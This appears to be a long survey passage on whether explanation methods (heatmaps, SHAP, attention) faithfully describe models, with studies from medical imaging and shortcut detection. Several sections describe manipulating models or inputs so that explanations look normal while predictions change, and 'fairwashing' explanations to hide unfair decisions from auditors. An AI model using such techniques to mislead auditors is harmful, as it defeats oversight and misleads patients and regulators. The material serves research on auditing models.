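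The margins are large, but the test suits AXE well. One feature determined nearly every prediction, so that feature alone was almost certain to predict the output. The correct explanation was also always among the candidates. An auditor with only a false explanation would see a score of about 0.75 and have to judge whether it was suspicious. A score in this range can arise by chance, because if a model gives 75% of people the same answer, always guessing that answer is right 75% of the time. However, the auditor could calculate AXE for each feature and would then find that gender or race predicted the decisions best.

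The 2025 paper also compared AXE with eight earlier scores, using seven explanation methods, four datasets, and both linear models and neural networks. One of the methods assigned random importance to the features. It did particularly well on the two sensitivity scores, and none of the earlier scores reliably separated it from the real methods.

All these experiments used tabular data, where a column means the same thing for every person. In photographs, an object can appear anywhere, so two pictures with similar values at the same few pixels may have nothing else in common. AXE would probably need features such as object parts, instead of pixels, to evaluate heatmaps of photographs.

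### Models that agree on all the data

AXE is calculated from the dataset, the model's predictions and the explanations. So if two models make the same predictions on the whole dataset, any given explanation has the same AXE score for both, however differently the models work.

Suppose one bank approves applicants whose income is above 0.5, another approves those who pay more than 0.2 in tax, and everyone pays 40% of their income in tax. The two banks make the same decision about every applicant, and ranking applicants by income or by tax produces the same neighbours. For either bank, attributing the decisions to income therefore gets the same AXE score as attributing them to tax, although only one of these explanations is correct for each bank.

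The score can even be higher for a feature the model never uses than for one it does. For example, a model might output yes when at least two of three features are positive, with each feature positive half the time, independently of the others. Each feature then matches the model's output in 75% of cases. If the dataset contains a fourth feature that always matches the output, an explanation naming it scores 1 with $n=1$, while an explanation naming one of the three features the model uses scores about 0.75. With $n=3$, an explanation naming all three would also score 1, but this would only tie with one that included the fourth.

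Two of the principles conflict here. Model relativism requires different explanations for the banks because they use different features, while on-manifold evaluation holds that their explanations should be equally good because they behave identically on real data. AXE follows on-manifold evaluation. Rawal and colleagues accept this for models that differ only off the manifold, and describe AXE as a way to distinguish members of a Rashomon set that make different predictions. But AXE cannot reveal whether two models with identical predictions use the same mechanism, because those predictions are its only information about the mechanism.

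A direct query can distinguish the two banks. The first bank accepts an applicant with an income of 0.6 who pays 0.18 in tax, and the second rejects them. No such applicant exists while the tax rate is 40%, but one would if the rate fell to 30%. Whether the query is fair depends on whether the auditor wants to describe past decisions or predict decisions after a change in the law.

*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) found this kind of divergence in policies, the rules by which an agent chooses each of a series of actions. The study used formal verification to confirm that several policies behaved identically in their original environment, with the same probability of every transition from one state to the next. Their saliency maps still differed, and their behaviour diverged when the environment changed. The policies therefore differed in ways that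 no record of their earlier behaviour could have revealed, but the divergence alone does not establish that each map highlighted the right features.

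## Heatmaps in medical imaging

Radiologists often look at a heatmap when deciding whether to accept a finding from AI software, according to *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2023). Medical images also make it easier to check whether a heatmap highlights the disease, because experts can mark where the disease is visible and compare that area with the map.

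### Eight methods on chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, trained networks on two public collections of chest X-rays. One has 10,675 images for detecting pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), with exact outlines of the affected area. The other has 14,863 images for detecting pneumonia, with boxes around the affected areas. They tested eight saliency methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients with and without smoothing, Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM and XRAI, which divides an image into regions and ranks them using Integrated Gradients.

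The researchers first tested whether the maps located the disease. They treated each pixel's score as a guess about whether the pixel lay inside the marked area, and calculated the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the marked area, and recall is the share of the marked area that the map highlights. A perfect map scores 1. For comparison, they also scored a network trained specifically to locate the disease and a single fixed map made by averaging all the marked areas in the training and validation images.

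| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Best heatmap (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Worst heatmap (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Fixed map, the same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI clearly beat the fixed map, which contains no information about the patient. For pneumonia, the SmoothGrad maps located the disease better when the network had random weights than after it was trained.

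A map can localize poorly and still be faithful, since the network may use evidence outside the marked area. Arun and colleagues give the example of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax and which a network may use to detect one.

The randomization test addresses fidelity more directly. Arun and colleagues randomized all the weights of an Inception v3 network and computed the structural similarity (SSIM) between maps of the same X-ray from before and after randomization. A method passed if, on average, these two maps were less alike than the trained network's maps of two different X-rays. The table gives the similarity after randomization, followed by this threshold.

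| Method | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.250 / 0.239, fail | 0.173 / 0.200, pass |
| SmoothGrad | 0.565 / 0.314, fail | 0.253 / 0.315, pass |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.306 / 0.239, fail | 0.230 / 0.212, fail |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 0.567 / 0.501, fail | 0.324 / 0.600, pass |
| XRAI | 0.814 / 0.631, fail | 0.723 / 0.646, fail |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 / 0.435, pass | 0.369 / 0.542, pass |
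| Guided Backpropagation | 0.355 / 0.359, pass | 0.234 / 0.299, pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 / 0.627, pass | 0.494 / 0.564, pass |

Five of the eight methods failed on pneumothorax and two on pneumonia. Some of these results are too close to the threshold to be strong evidence. On pneumothorax, the gradient failed by 0.011, while Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation passed by 0.005 and 0.004. Guided Backpropagation stayed above the threshold until the last layer was randomized, which is consistent with Nie and colleagues' finding that its maps hardly depend on the upper layers. XRAI failed by a wide margin on pneumothorax, although it located both diseases better than any other method.

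The results also vary with the type of image. Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations*, applied similar criteria to networks that diagnose bone and joint conditions. Integrated Gradients and XRAI, which had failed on both sets of chest X-rays, passed the sensitivity test, as did the gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM. As in the chest X-ray study, no method met all four criteria.

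### Different maps for the same patient

The other two criteria concern networks trained separately on the same data. Arun and colleagues call a method repeatable if two networks with the same architecture give similar maps, and reproducible if networks with different architectures do. They tested repeatability with two Inception v3 networks, and reproducibility with Inception v3 and DenseNet121.

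The three networks were about equally accurate. The usual measure in medicine is the AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. Their AUCs were 0.889, 0.907 and 0.909 for pneumothorax, and 0.936, 0.940 and 0.927 for pneumonia.

The models' maps were often quite different. For pneumothorax, average similarity between the two Inception networks' maps ranged from 0.176 (SmoothGrad) to 0.643 (XRAI). Between the two architectures, it ranged from 0.169 (gradient) to 0.487 (XRAI). A hospital that replaced its software with an equally accurate version could therefore get a different heatmap for the same X-ray, and a doctor could not tell which map to believe.

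The networks may form a Rashomon set, in which case both maps could be right. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that two models need not have the same explanation. Networks with similar AUCs can also disagree about individual patients, so some of the maps may explain different predictions.

Pairs of networks trained to outline the pneumothorax produced much more similar maps, with an average SSIM of 0.976. But both networks in each pair were trained to reproduce the same outlines. A pneumothorax also usually covers a small part of the image, and SSIM is high wherever both maps are blank.

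High agreement between maps can also be misleading. XRAI had the most repeatable maps, but for pneumothorax a trained network's XRAI maps were more similar to those of the same network with random weights (0.814) than to those of a second trained network (0.643). This is probably partly because XRAI divides the image into regions, whose outlines can make maps look alike whatever the network has learned.

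### X-rays altered to separate the map from the diagnosis

Zhang and colleagues objected that tests like these assess a method in general, but not whether its maps follow a particular model's predictions. They trained ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121 on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, to detect five conditions, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. They then altered 202 test images so slightly that the changes were hard to see.

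In one experiment, they moved the map towards a square in the top right corner while keeping the prediction the same. *Overlooked Trustworthiness of Explainability in Medical AI* (2021), a preprint by most of the same researchers, had already shown that changes to the input could do this on CheXpert. The later paper added the opposite experiment, in which the alteration reversed the prediction but left the map nearly the same. The table gives the range of results across both networks and seven attribution methods, with each result averaged over the five conditions.

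| | Map moved | Prediction reversed |
|---|---|---|
| AUC on the original images | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| AUC on the altered images | 0.88 | 0.01–0.05 |
| Similarity to the original map | 0.32–0.54 | 0.76–0.88 |
| Similarity to the target square | 0.65–0.94 | not applicable |

An AUC near zero means the networks almost always gave healthy patients higher scores than sick ones. For one patient, the predicted probability of atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung) fell from 67.1% to 2%, while the maps stayed similar. The highlighted area would have seemed to support either prediction equally well.

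A simple model shows how this is possible. Suppose the logit for a disease is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.05 or −0.05, and one X-ray has a logit of 2.5, a probability of 92%. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the logit reduces it by

$$10{,}000\times0.05\times0.01=5,$$

so the probability drops to 8%. The gradient map is the list of weights, so it does not change at all. The scores from gradient times input must add up to the new logit, but each of them changes by only 0.0005, which nobody would notice in a picture.

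The unchanged gradient map is correct for this model, because the weight on each pixel has not changed. Reading the map as evidence for the diagnosis would be a mistake, since the same sensitivity can accompany a high or a low probability of disease.

The similarity is more striking for gradient maps than for XRAI maps. In Arun and colleagues' pneumonia data, the gradient maps of two different patients had an average similarity of 0.200, so the values of 0.77 and 0.78 for the altered CheXpert images are high. XRAI maps of different patients reached 0.646, so the XRAI values of 0.78 and 0.87 for the altered images are less remarkable. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different data and networks.

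Zhang and colleagues summarise each experiment with the prediction–saliency correlation, which compares how much the prediction changed with how much the map changed. It ranges from −1 to 1, and they consider values above 0.5 high. It was at most 0.26 when they reversed the predictions and at most 0.13 when they moved the maps. These values are low partly because the researchers chose each alteration to change either the prediction or the map, but not both. The results therefore indicate how badly a map can fail but don't measure how often this happens on ordinary X-rays.

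The researchers then used three networks of their own to alter images, and tested the altered images on a commercial prototype whose design they could not inspect. The prototype's average AUC for four conditions fell by 8.6%, while the similarity of its heatmaps to the originals stayed above 0.88. The effect was much smaller than on the networks they could inspect, but it shows that the weakness extends beyond research models.

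Zhang and colleagues also asked two radiologists to pick out the altered image in 270 pairs. The one with 15 years of experience in chest imaging was right 44.8% of the time, and the one with two years was right 23.3% of the time. The researchers conclude that the changes are difficult to spot. But guessing would give about 50%, so unless some pairs went unanswered, 23.3% suggests that the less experienced radiologist did see differences and mistook the original for the altered image. That score is therefore weak evidence that the changes were invisible.

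### A ranking that depends on the test

A hospital might want to use the most faithful heatmap method. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) found in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* that which method scores best depends on how the test is set up. They trained a vision transformer to classify breast MRI scans as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and ran deletion tests on 116 scans. Each method's score is the network's average confidence during the deletions, so lower is better.

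Three of the four patch-removal techniques replaced the patch with black, white or the scan's own darkest value. The fourth, attention masking, left the patch out of the transformer's calculations. The table compares four heatmap methods with removal in random order. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM combine attention weights with gradients. HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that multiplies gradients and activations cell by cell.

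| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, HiResCAM did slightly worse than random removal, and no method did much better than random. With attention masking, all four methods clearly beat random removal. The black value lay far outside the range of real scans, so the patches probably disrupted the network wherever they were placed. A tester who used only black patches might have concluded that all the maps were useless.

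The same two methods did best in every column, and the differences between them were well within the margin of error. The choice of test therefore affected how good the methods looked more than which ones did best.

The ranking depended more on whether the maps were class-specific. Plain attention gives the same map for every class, while Grad-CAM gives a separate map for each. To compare them on equal terms, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each gradient-based method's maps over the three classes. This raised Grad-CAM's score under attention masking, where lower is better, from 0.336 to 0.475, making it worse than last-layer attention at 0.407. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore came from using class-specific maps.

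The classifier was only 57% accurate. Poolpol and colleagues rightly argue that a faithful map should describe a weak model as well as a strong one, but the ranking may differ for a better model, and the study covers only one task and one architecture.

### What clinicians do with the maps

Clinicians usually judge a map by whether it highlights what they would look at. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, showed Grad-CAM maps to 12 British radiographers qualified to diagnose from X-rays. Each assessed 18 examinations of the arm, hand or shoulder. In the 144 cases where a radiographer saw an abnormality, the map matched all the areas they had identified in 22.2%, some in 31.9% and none in 45.8%.

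The radiographers' majority verdict nevertheless matched the network's diagnosis in 26 of the study's 30 examinations. The radiographers often accepted the network's diagnosis but rejected its map. Either the maps misrepresented the network, or the network relied on something other than the visible injury. Rainey and colleagues did not test the maps' fidelity, so their study cannot show which is true.

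The more radiographers disagreed with a map, the less they tended to trust the system (rank correlation −0.58). This is reasonable if the map is faithful, but it also means that a plausible map can lead them to trust a network that does not deserve it. The maps had little influence on diagnoses. Radiographers said in only two of 216 assessments that they would change their mind after seeing the map and the network's answer.

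*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* (2024), a systematic review, covers seven studies of medical imaging. Four found that explanations were associated with greater trust, two found little or no effect, and one had unclear results.

Two experiments suggest that when a neural network improves diagnoses, most of the benefit comes from its prediction, not the heatmap. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2022) asked four radiologists to classify 200 suspicious breast lesions as benign or malignant. Their accuracy was 75.0% without help, 75.3% with a heatmap, and 77.8% when they also saw the network's prediction and its certainty. When radiologists changed their answer because of the heatmap alone, 55% of the changes were wrong.

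*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes the other experiment, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The increase from adding the map was not statistically significant.

Surgeons also prefer to know how certain a system is. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* (Khan, Adams and colleagues, 2026), 47 neurosurgeons viewed a still image from pituitary surgery on which software had outlined important structures, then rated five kinds of additional information. A map of the system's certainty received the highest average satisfaction score, 4.18, and a saliency map the lowest, 3.62. The surgeons did not rank the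 saliency map significantly above the outlines alone. One objected that the map showed where the system was looking but not how confident the system was. Another wrote that it emphasised obvious structures over the boundaries between them, where surgery is most dangerous.

Khan and colleagues drew these displays by hand for illustration instead of computing them from a model. The study therefore measures what surgeons want to know, and the low rating would apply even to a perfectly faithful saliency map.

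Three of Jungmann and colleagues' four radiologists valued the heatmap as a check on the network's quality. They said that a certainty of 70% to 80% and a plausible map could persuade them to revise a diagnosis. This use depends heavily on the map's fidelity. Zhang and colleagues' altered X-rays could pass such a check, because the map looked much the same after the alteration made the diagnosis wrong. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), another review, accordingly recommends treating heatmaps as information to support a decision, not as proof that a model is safe.

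### Maps that only have to locate an abnormality

A heatmap used only to direct a doctor's attention can be useful without being faithful. If it highlights part of a lung and the radiologist finds a tumour there, it doesn't matter to the patient whether the network relied on that area. The radiologist can use the scan to check the location, but not the network's reasoning.

The most favourable results come from *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026). Three radiologists assessed 912 images, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they needed about 25% less time. The maps also overlapped well with the tumours the radiologists had marked, with the overlap averaging 72% of the area covered by either.

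Part of this improvement may have come from seeing the same images a second time. The comparison also does not separate the effect of the map from that of a plain alert that the network had found something. In the neurosurgeons' experiment, such an alert accounted for most of the benefit. Good overlap is also not typical of all medical images. Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'* reports on a comparison in which all seven attribution methods were worse than radiologists at locating ten conditions on chest X-rays.

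Arun and colleagues recommend using a network trained to locate the disease when location matters, and theirs outperformed every heatmap they tested. Experts must spend time drawing outlines or boxes on the images used to train such a network, while a heatmap needs only a classifier trained on diagnoses. Without marked training images, a heatmap may be the practical choice, but a hospital would still need some marked images to test it. A radiologist who looks only at the areas the map highlights could miss whatever it leaves out. In the lung cancer study, the maps missed or only faintly highlighted three to five tumours, typically those smaller than 3 millimetres or with low contrast, which are also hard for people to see.

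## Whether manipulable heatmaps are therefore unfaithful

A doctor who uses a heatmap to check a diagnosis has to trust that the map describes the network accurately. The manipulation experiments seem to rule this out, but it takes several steps to get from "the map can be manipulated" to "the map is not an accurate account of the decision":

1. Two models that make the same predictions reach them in the same way.
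2. A faithful attribution method gives the same map to two models that work in the same way.
3. Researchers have produced models with the same predictions and different maps.
4. The attribution method is therefore unfaithful to at least one of these models.
5. A method that is unfaithful to one model is unreliable for others too.
6. An ordinary network's heatmap is therefore not an accurate account of its decision.

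Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, identified the assumptions behind such arguments in research on language models. The "model assumption" is even stronger than the first step. It holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The "prediction assumption" holds that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Tests of heatmaps rely on a "linearity assumption", which holds that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Jacovi and Goldberg are describing what other researchers assume, and they leave the validity of these assumptions to later work. They say that they do not necessarily endorse the linearity assumption.

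### Models that agree for different reasons

The model assumption is false if "reasoning" means the steps of a computation, because two programs can always give the same answers through different steps. For example, one program can test whether a number is divisible by 6 by dividing it, and another by checking that the last digit is even and the digits add up to a multiple of 3.

The assumption is more defensible if "reasoning" means how the output depends on the input. Two models with the same output on every possible input then reason alike by definition, which is the idea behind implementation invariance. But most researchers compare models only on real data, where agreement is much weaker evidence that the models reason alike. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, trained a linear regression and a random forest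 on diabetes data. The two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet their SHAP explanations differed even for a patient on whom they agreed. The regression computes a weighted sum and the forest combines many decision trees, so they use the data differently and both explanations may be right.

The same objection applies to manipulated models, which may compute something different from the originals. However, Heo and colleagues' manipulated network responded to a deletion test almost exactly as the original did.

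Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, point out that a deletion test is itself a kind of attribution method, so it favours methods that resemble it. They compared three methods on a BERT sentiment classifier. Leave-one-out, which scores each word by deleting it, did best when the test deleted the top-ranked words (0.541, against 0.477 and 0.466 for the other two). A method that scores words by replacing them with likely alternatives did best when the test replaced the top-ranked words in the same way (0.391, against 0.378 and 0.324). The third method, which works by blanking out words, did best when the test blanked out the unimportant words. This bias is a serious problem for ranking attribution methods, but it matters less for Heo and colleagues' test, which compared two networks under the same deletions.

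Other demonstrations don't depend on a deletion test. Viering and colleagues' rewritten VGG-16 produces the same logits as the original for every possible image, apart from rounding. Pruthi and colleagues' biography classifier could not have been 100% accurate without using the pronouns that its attention map left out. These cases support the fourth step for Grad-CAM and attention, but not for every attribution method.

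The conclusion is less clear when outputs are only nearly equal. Viering and colleagues also built a version that changes each logit by up to 0.01 and produces a false map that varies from photo to photo. They ask whether implementation invariance should extend to models with extremely similar predictions. If it did, the plain gradient would violate it, because a tiny ripple in the output can have a steep slope.

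### Similar inputs with different maps

Ju and colleagues tested the prediction assumption with a model whose choice of evidence they could observe. One part of the model selects about 20% of the words in a film review, and another part classifies the review from those words alone, with 85.6% accuracy. They then replaced words with synonyms, looking for versions that kept the prediction but changed the selection as much as possible.

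With up to 10% of the words replaced, 31.8% of the reviews had a version for which the model selected none of the same words, even counting synonyms as the same. This rose to 50.5% with 20% replaced. A faithful map would have to change in these cases. The search looked for the worst case, so it doesn't establish how often this happens with ordinary edits. The part of the model that selects words also reads the whole review and could encode its prediction in its choice of words, so different selections don't strictly prove different reasoning. But we clearly can't infer much about the evidence from the prediction alone, particularly when there are only two classes and random reasoning would give the same answer half the time.

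Stable maps can be undesirable. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that in general no single attribution method can both show people how to improve their outcome and change only slightly when the input does. Suppose a lender grants only loans of up to \$10,000 or at least \$20,000, and applicants can change their request by at most \$5,000. Someone who asked for \$14,900 has to lower the amount, and someone who asked for \$15,100 has to raise it, so a useful score for the amount is negative for the first and positive for the second. If the score changes gradually, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it doesn't show which way to change the amount even though an applicant there could still get a loan.

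### What an accurate gradient leaves out

The second step also depends on what the map is supposed to describe. The map for Anders and colleagues' manipulated loan model shows the model's gradients correctly, so the mistake may be reading those gradients as a list of reasons for the model's decision.

This defence is correct but proves too little, because any procedure accurately reports whatever it computes, including one that turns the weights into random noise. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) rightly argue that attribution methods compute mathematical properties of a model, which people interpret as "importance", and that this interpretation needs justifying. For some questions, it has no justification. Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem shows, for instance, that Integrated Gradients and SHAP scores alone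 cannot establish whether raising a feature would raise the output.

Bordt and colleagues go further, arguing that a complicated model's decision has no unique true reason. They applied four explanation methods to one income prediction from a single model. SHAP gave the first of the 12 features a large score, while DiCE ranked the ninth highest. They compare choosing between such explanations to choosing between two ways of grouping the same data, neither of which is "more correct".

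That argument is persuasive when several features really contribute and the methods only divide the credit differently. But if a model ignores a feature completely, an explanation that presents that feature as the main reason is wrong, however it divides the credit among the rest.

### From one counterexample to every network

The fifth step is the weakest. A single counterexample refutes the claim that a method is faithful to every model, but it is weak evidence about a particular network that nobody has manipulated. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this style of disproof unproductive because an explanation simplifies a model and loses information, so researchers will always find cases where it goes wrong. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and propose measuring degrees of fidelity instead, for particular models, tasks or kinds of input.

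Viering and colleagues likewise call Grad-CAM useful for normally trained networks. If manipulated models are rare, they pose little risk to a typical user.

One reply is that usefulness is not evidence of fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works.

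Well-meaning developers can also produce the same mismatch. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) studied training meant to make networks use the right evidence. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added a shortcut, such as a coloured square in the corner that matched the label up to 95% of the time. Some networks learned with a penalty on their heatmaps, much like the one Chefer and colleagues used. Others also learned from images showing only the clothing.

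The heatmap penalties raised the share of the map's scores that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average. But accuracy on test images where the shortcut was random rose by at most 1.6 points on average, compared with up to 4.8 for training on the clothing alone. The maps came to look right without a comparable change in the models' behaviour. Chefer and colleagues had more success, so the outcome depends on the task and the penalty.

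Improving a network's behaviour did not guarantee more faithful maps either. When the background was a strong shortcut, training a ResNet18 on the clothing alone made it more accurate and more reliant on the clothing. But all six attribution methods scored worse on a test that altered pixels in order of importance. The uncorrected networks' maps could score well on this test because they correctly highlighted the shortcut.

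### Networks with planted evidence

To measure how often maps fail on honestly trained networks, researchers need experiments in which they know what the network uses. Zhou and colleagues arranged this by changing the training data. They took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned the labels at random, so nothing about the birds could predict the labels. They then altered part of every photograph with a positive label by blurring it, adding noise or a watermark, or changing its brightness or hue. A network could do better than chance only by detecting the alteration.

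They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks in this way, and 70% exceeded 95% accuracy. For those networks, they measured the share of the heatmap's scores $s_i$ that fell within the region $F$ where the alteration could appear:

$$\mathrm{Attr}\%(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_i|s_i|}$$

The region counts even in photographs without the alteration, because a network can use the absence of a watermark as evidence for the negative class. Zhou and colleagues expected a share close to 100%. None of the five methods (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) reached this consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69%. The regions covered 40% of the image on average, so a random map would score 40%.

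These figures make the maps look worse than they are. A 69% share means that a pixel inside the region scores, on average, about 3.3 times as much as one outside. If the region covered a tenth of the image and its pixels scored ten times as much as the rest, the highlight would be obvious, but the region's share would be only 53%. A network may also detect a change in hue by comparing the region with its surroundings, in which case some of the attribution belongs to the surroundings.

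Other results are stronger evidence against the heatmaps. As a network becomes more accurate during training, it must rely more on the alteration, but only SHAP maps of watermarks consistently reflected this. The maps often showed the presence of a watermark more reliably than its absence, so they could mislead people about the reasons for a negative prediction. SHAP was also better at finding conspicuous watermarks than faint ones, although developers need the most help with artefacts they cannot easily see.

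In another experiment, the labels still matched the bird species in a proportion $r$ of cases, so a network could use both the bird and the alteration. A perfect network is 100% accurate with the altered region, 50% accurate with no information, and at most $r$ accurate with the rest of the image alone. The Shapley value then assigns the region at least this share of the credit:

$$\frac{\tfrac12\big[(1-0.5)+(1-r)\big]}{1-0.5}=1.5-r$$

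For $r=0.7$ the share is at least 80%. Across 120 networks, SHAP's scores for watermarks fell as $r$ rose, as expected, but its scores for the other alterations did not. SHAP divides up an individual output rather than the accuracy, so its scores need not match the formula exactly. Still, a map that does not change when the bird becomes more informative is a poor guide to what the network uses.

Attention did worse in a test by Zhou and colleagues, who assigned random labels to beer reviews, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The model was over 97% accurate, so it must have used the articles, but they received only 8.6% of the attention while making up 7.9% of the words. Their average share of attention over 11 training runs was 10.3%. The model was a BiLSTM, so it may have passed information about the articles to neighbouring words. Pruthi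 and colleagues' model did this under a penalty on attention, but this model had no such penalty.

### Shortcuts the user does not know about

Zhou and colleagues knew where to look, but a developer searching for an unexpected fault does not. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand and knee X-rays and dog photographs. They added one of three signals to the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They classed a network as relying on the signal if adding it to other images changed the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time for each of the three signals.

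They then ran both kinds of network on images with the tag and compared the heatmaps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The table gives the structural similarity (SSIM).

| Method | Hands, network uses tag | Hands, normal network | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
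| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the network used it, so a developer who saw the tag highlighted could not tell from this alone whether the network relied on it. For the dog photographs, the gradient maps of the normal network were even closer to the ideal map. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

Developers who don't know about the tag may inspect only images without it. On such hand X-rays, the two kinds of network produced maps with a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for the first three methods and 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. The lower values mean that the maps did differ, but this would not reveal a fault, because a developer has only one of the two networks and Arun and colleagues found differences of this size between equally accurate chest X-ray networks. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*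 (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median rating for the faulty classifier was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants knew about possible shortcuts. The maps made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. The median fell to 2 only among participants who knew about possible shortcuts and used TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user specifies.

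Later tests are more favourable to heatmaps when the shortcut is visible and someone knows to look for it. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a classifier trained to associate a white square in the corner with cars. On marked images, the highest score fell within the square in 96% of gradient maps and 100% of Grad-CAM maps. On unmarked images, it fell in the same corner in 56% of gradient maps and 92% of Grad-CAM maps, which may be correct if the network checks there for the missing square. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports that Grad-CAM could not reveal a planted patch in a misclassified image that did not contain it, and recommends examining the training images instead.

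Looking at many images together may also help. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combines heatmaps with maps that divide each image into regions, and summarises the results over a dataset. This revealed shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of the images.

When the true evidence is unknown, researchers can compare heatmaps with pictures made without using the model. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, did this for detectors of AI-generated photographs in online shop reviews. They tested whether deleting the regions a map highlighted changed the detector's score more than deleting random regions did. For one detector, which called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, no map beat random deletion. For a better detector, 12 of 17 maps did so on edited photographs and 8 on fully generated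 ones, but no version of Grad-CAM did on either kind. Kuturin and colleagues stress that passing this test does not make a map faithful, but the difference between the detectors supports Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to assess fidelity model by model.

### Who produces the explanation

How much the manipulation experiments matter also depends on who produces the map. Bordt and colleagues call a context cooperative if the people giving and receiving an explanation want the same thing, as when developers debug their own model. They call it adversarial if those people's interests conflict, as when a bank has to explain a refusal to a customer who may contest it.

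Developers debugging their own model know its structure and have no reason to fool themselves. Ju and colleagues argue that attacks such as Wang and colleagues' facade fail against anyone who can see that the model contains a second network. Developers can also test an attribution method before using it. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", in which developers train a model that has to use a known feature and check whether the method highlights it. If a heatmap then suggests a shortcut in the real model, they can remove the suspected feature from some images and see whether the predictions change. A wrong map may waste their time, but missing a shortcut because no map reveals it is more dangerous.

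In an adversarial context, the rarity of manipulated models is not reassuring, because the party choosing the model has a motive to manipulate it. Knowing the model's structure may not help either, since Heo and colleagues manipulated heatmaps by changing only the weights. Baniecki and Biecek also describe compromised models that researchers have built to produce normal-looking heatmaps. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* concludes that explanations should not serve as proof that a decision process is fair.

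Even without tampering, the bank can choose among attribution methods, their settings and equally accurate models until it gets a convenient explanation, as Bordt and colleagues point out. It can also choose which people SHAP compares the applicant with. In an artificial example with two groups, comparing a person with their own group instead of with everyone moved almost all the credit from one feature to the other. An examiner would struggle to object because each choice is defensible on its own.

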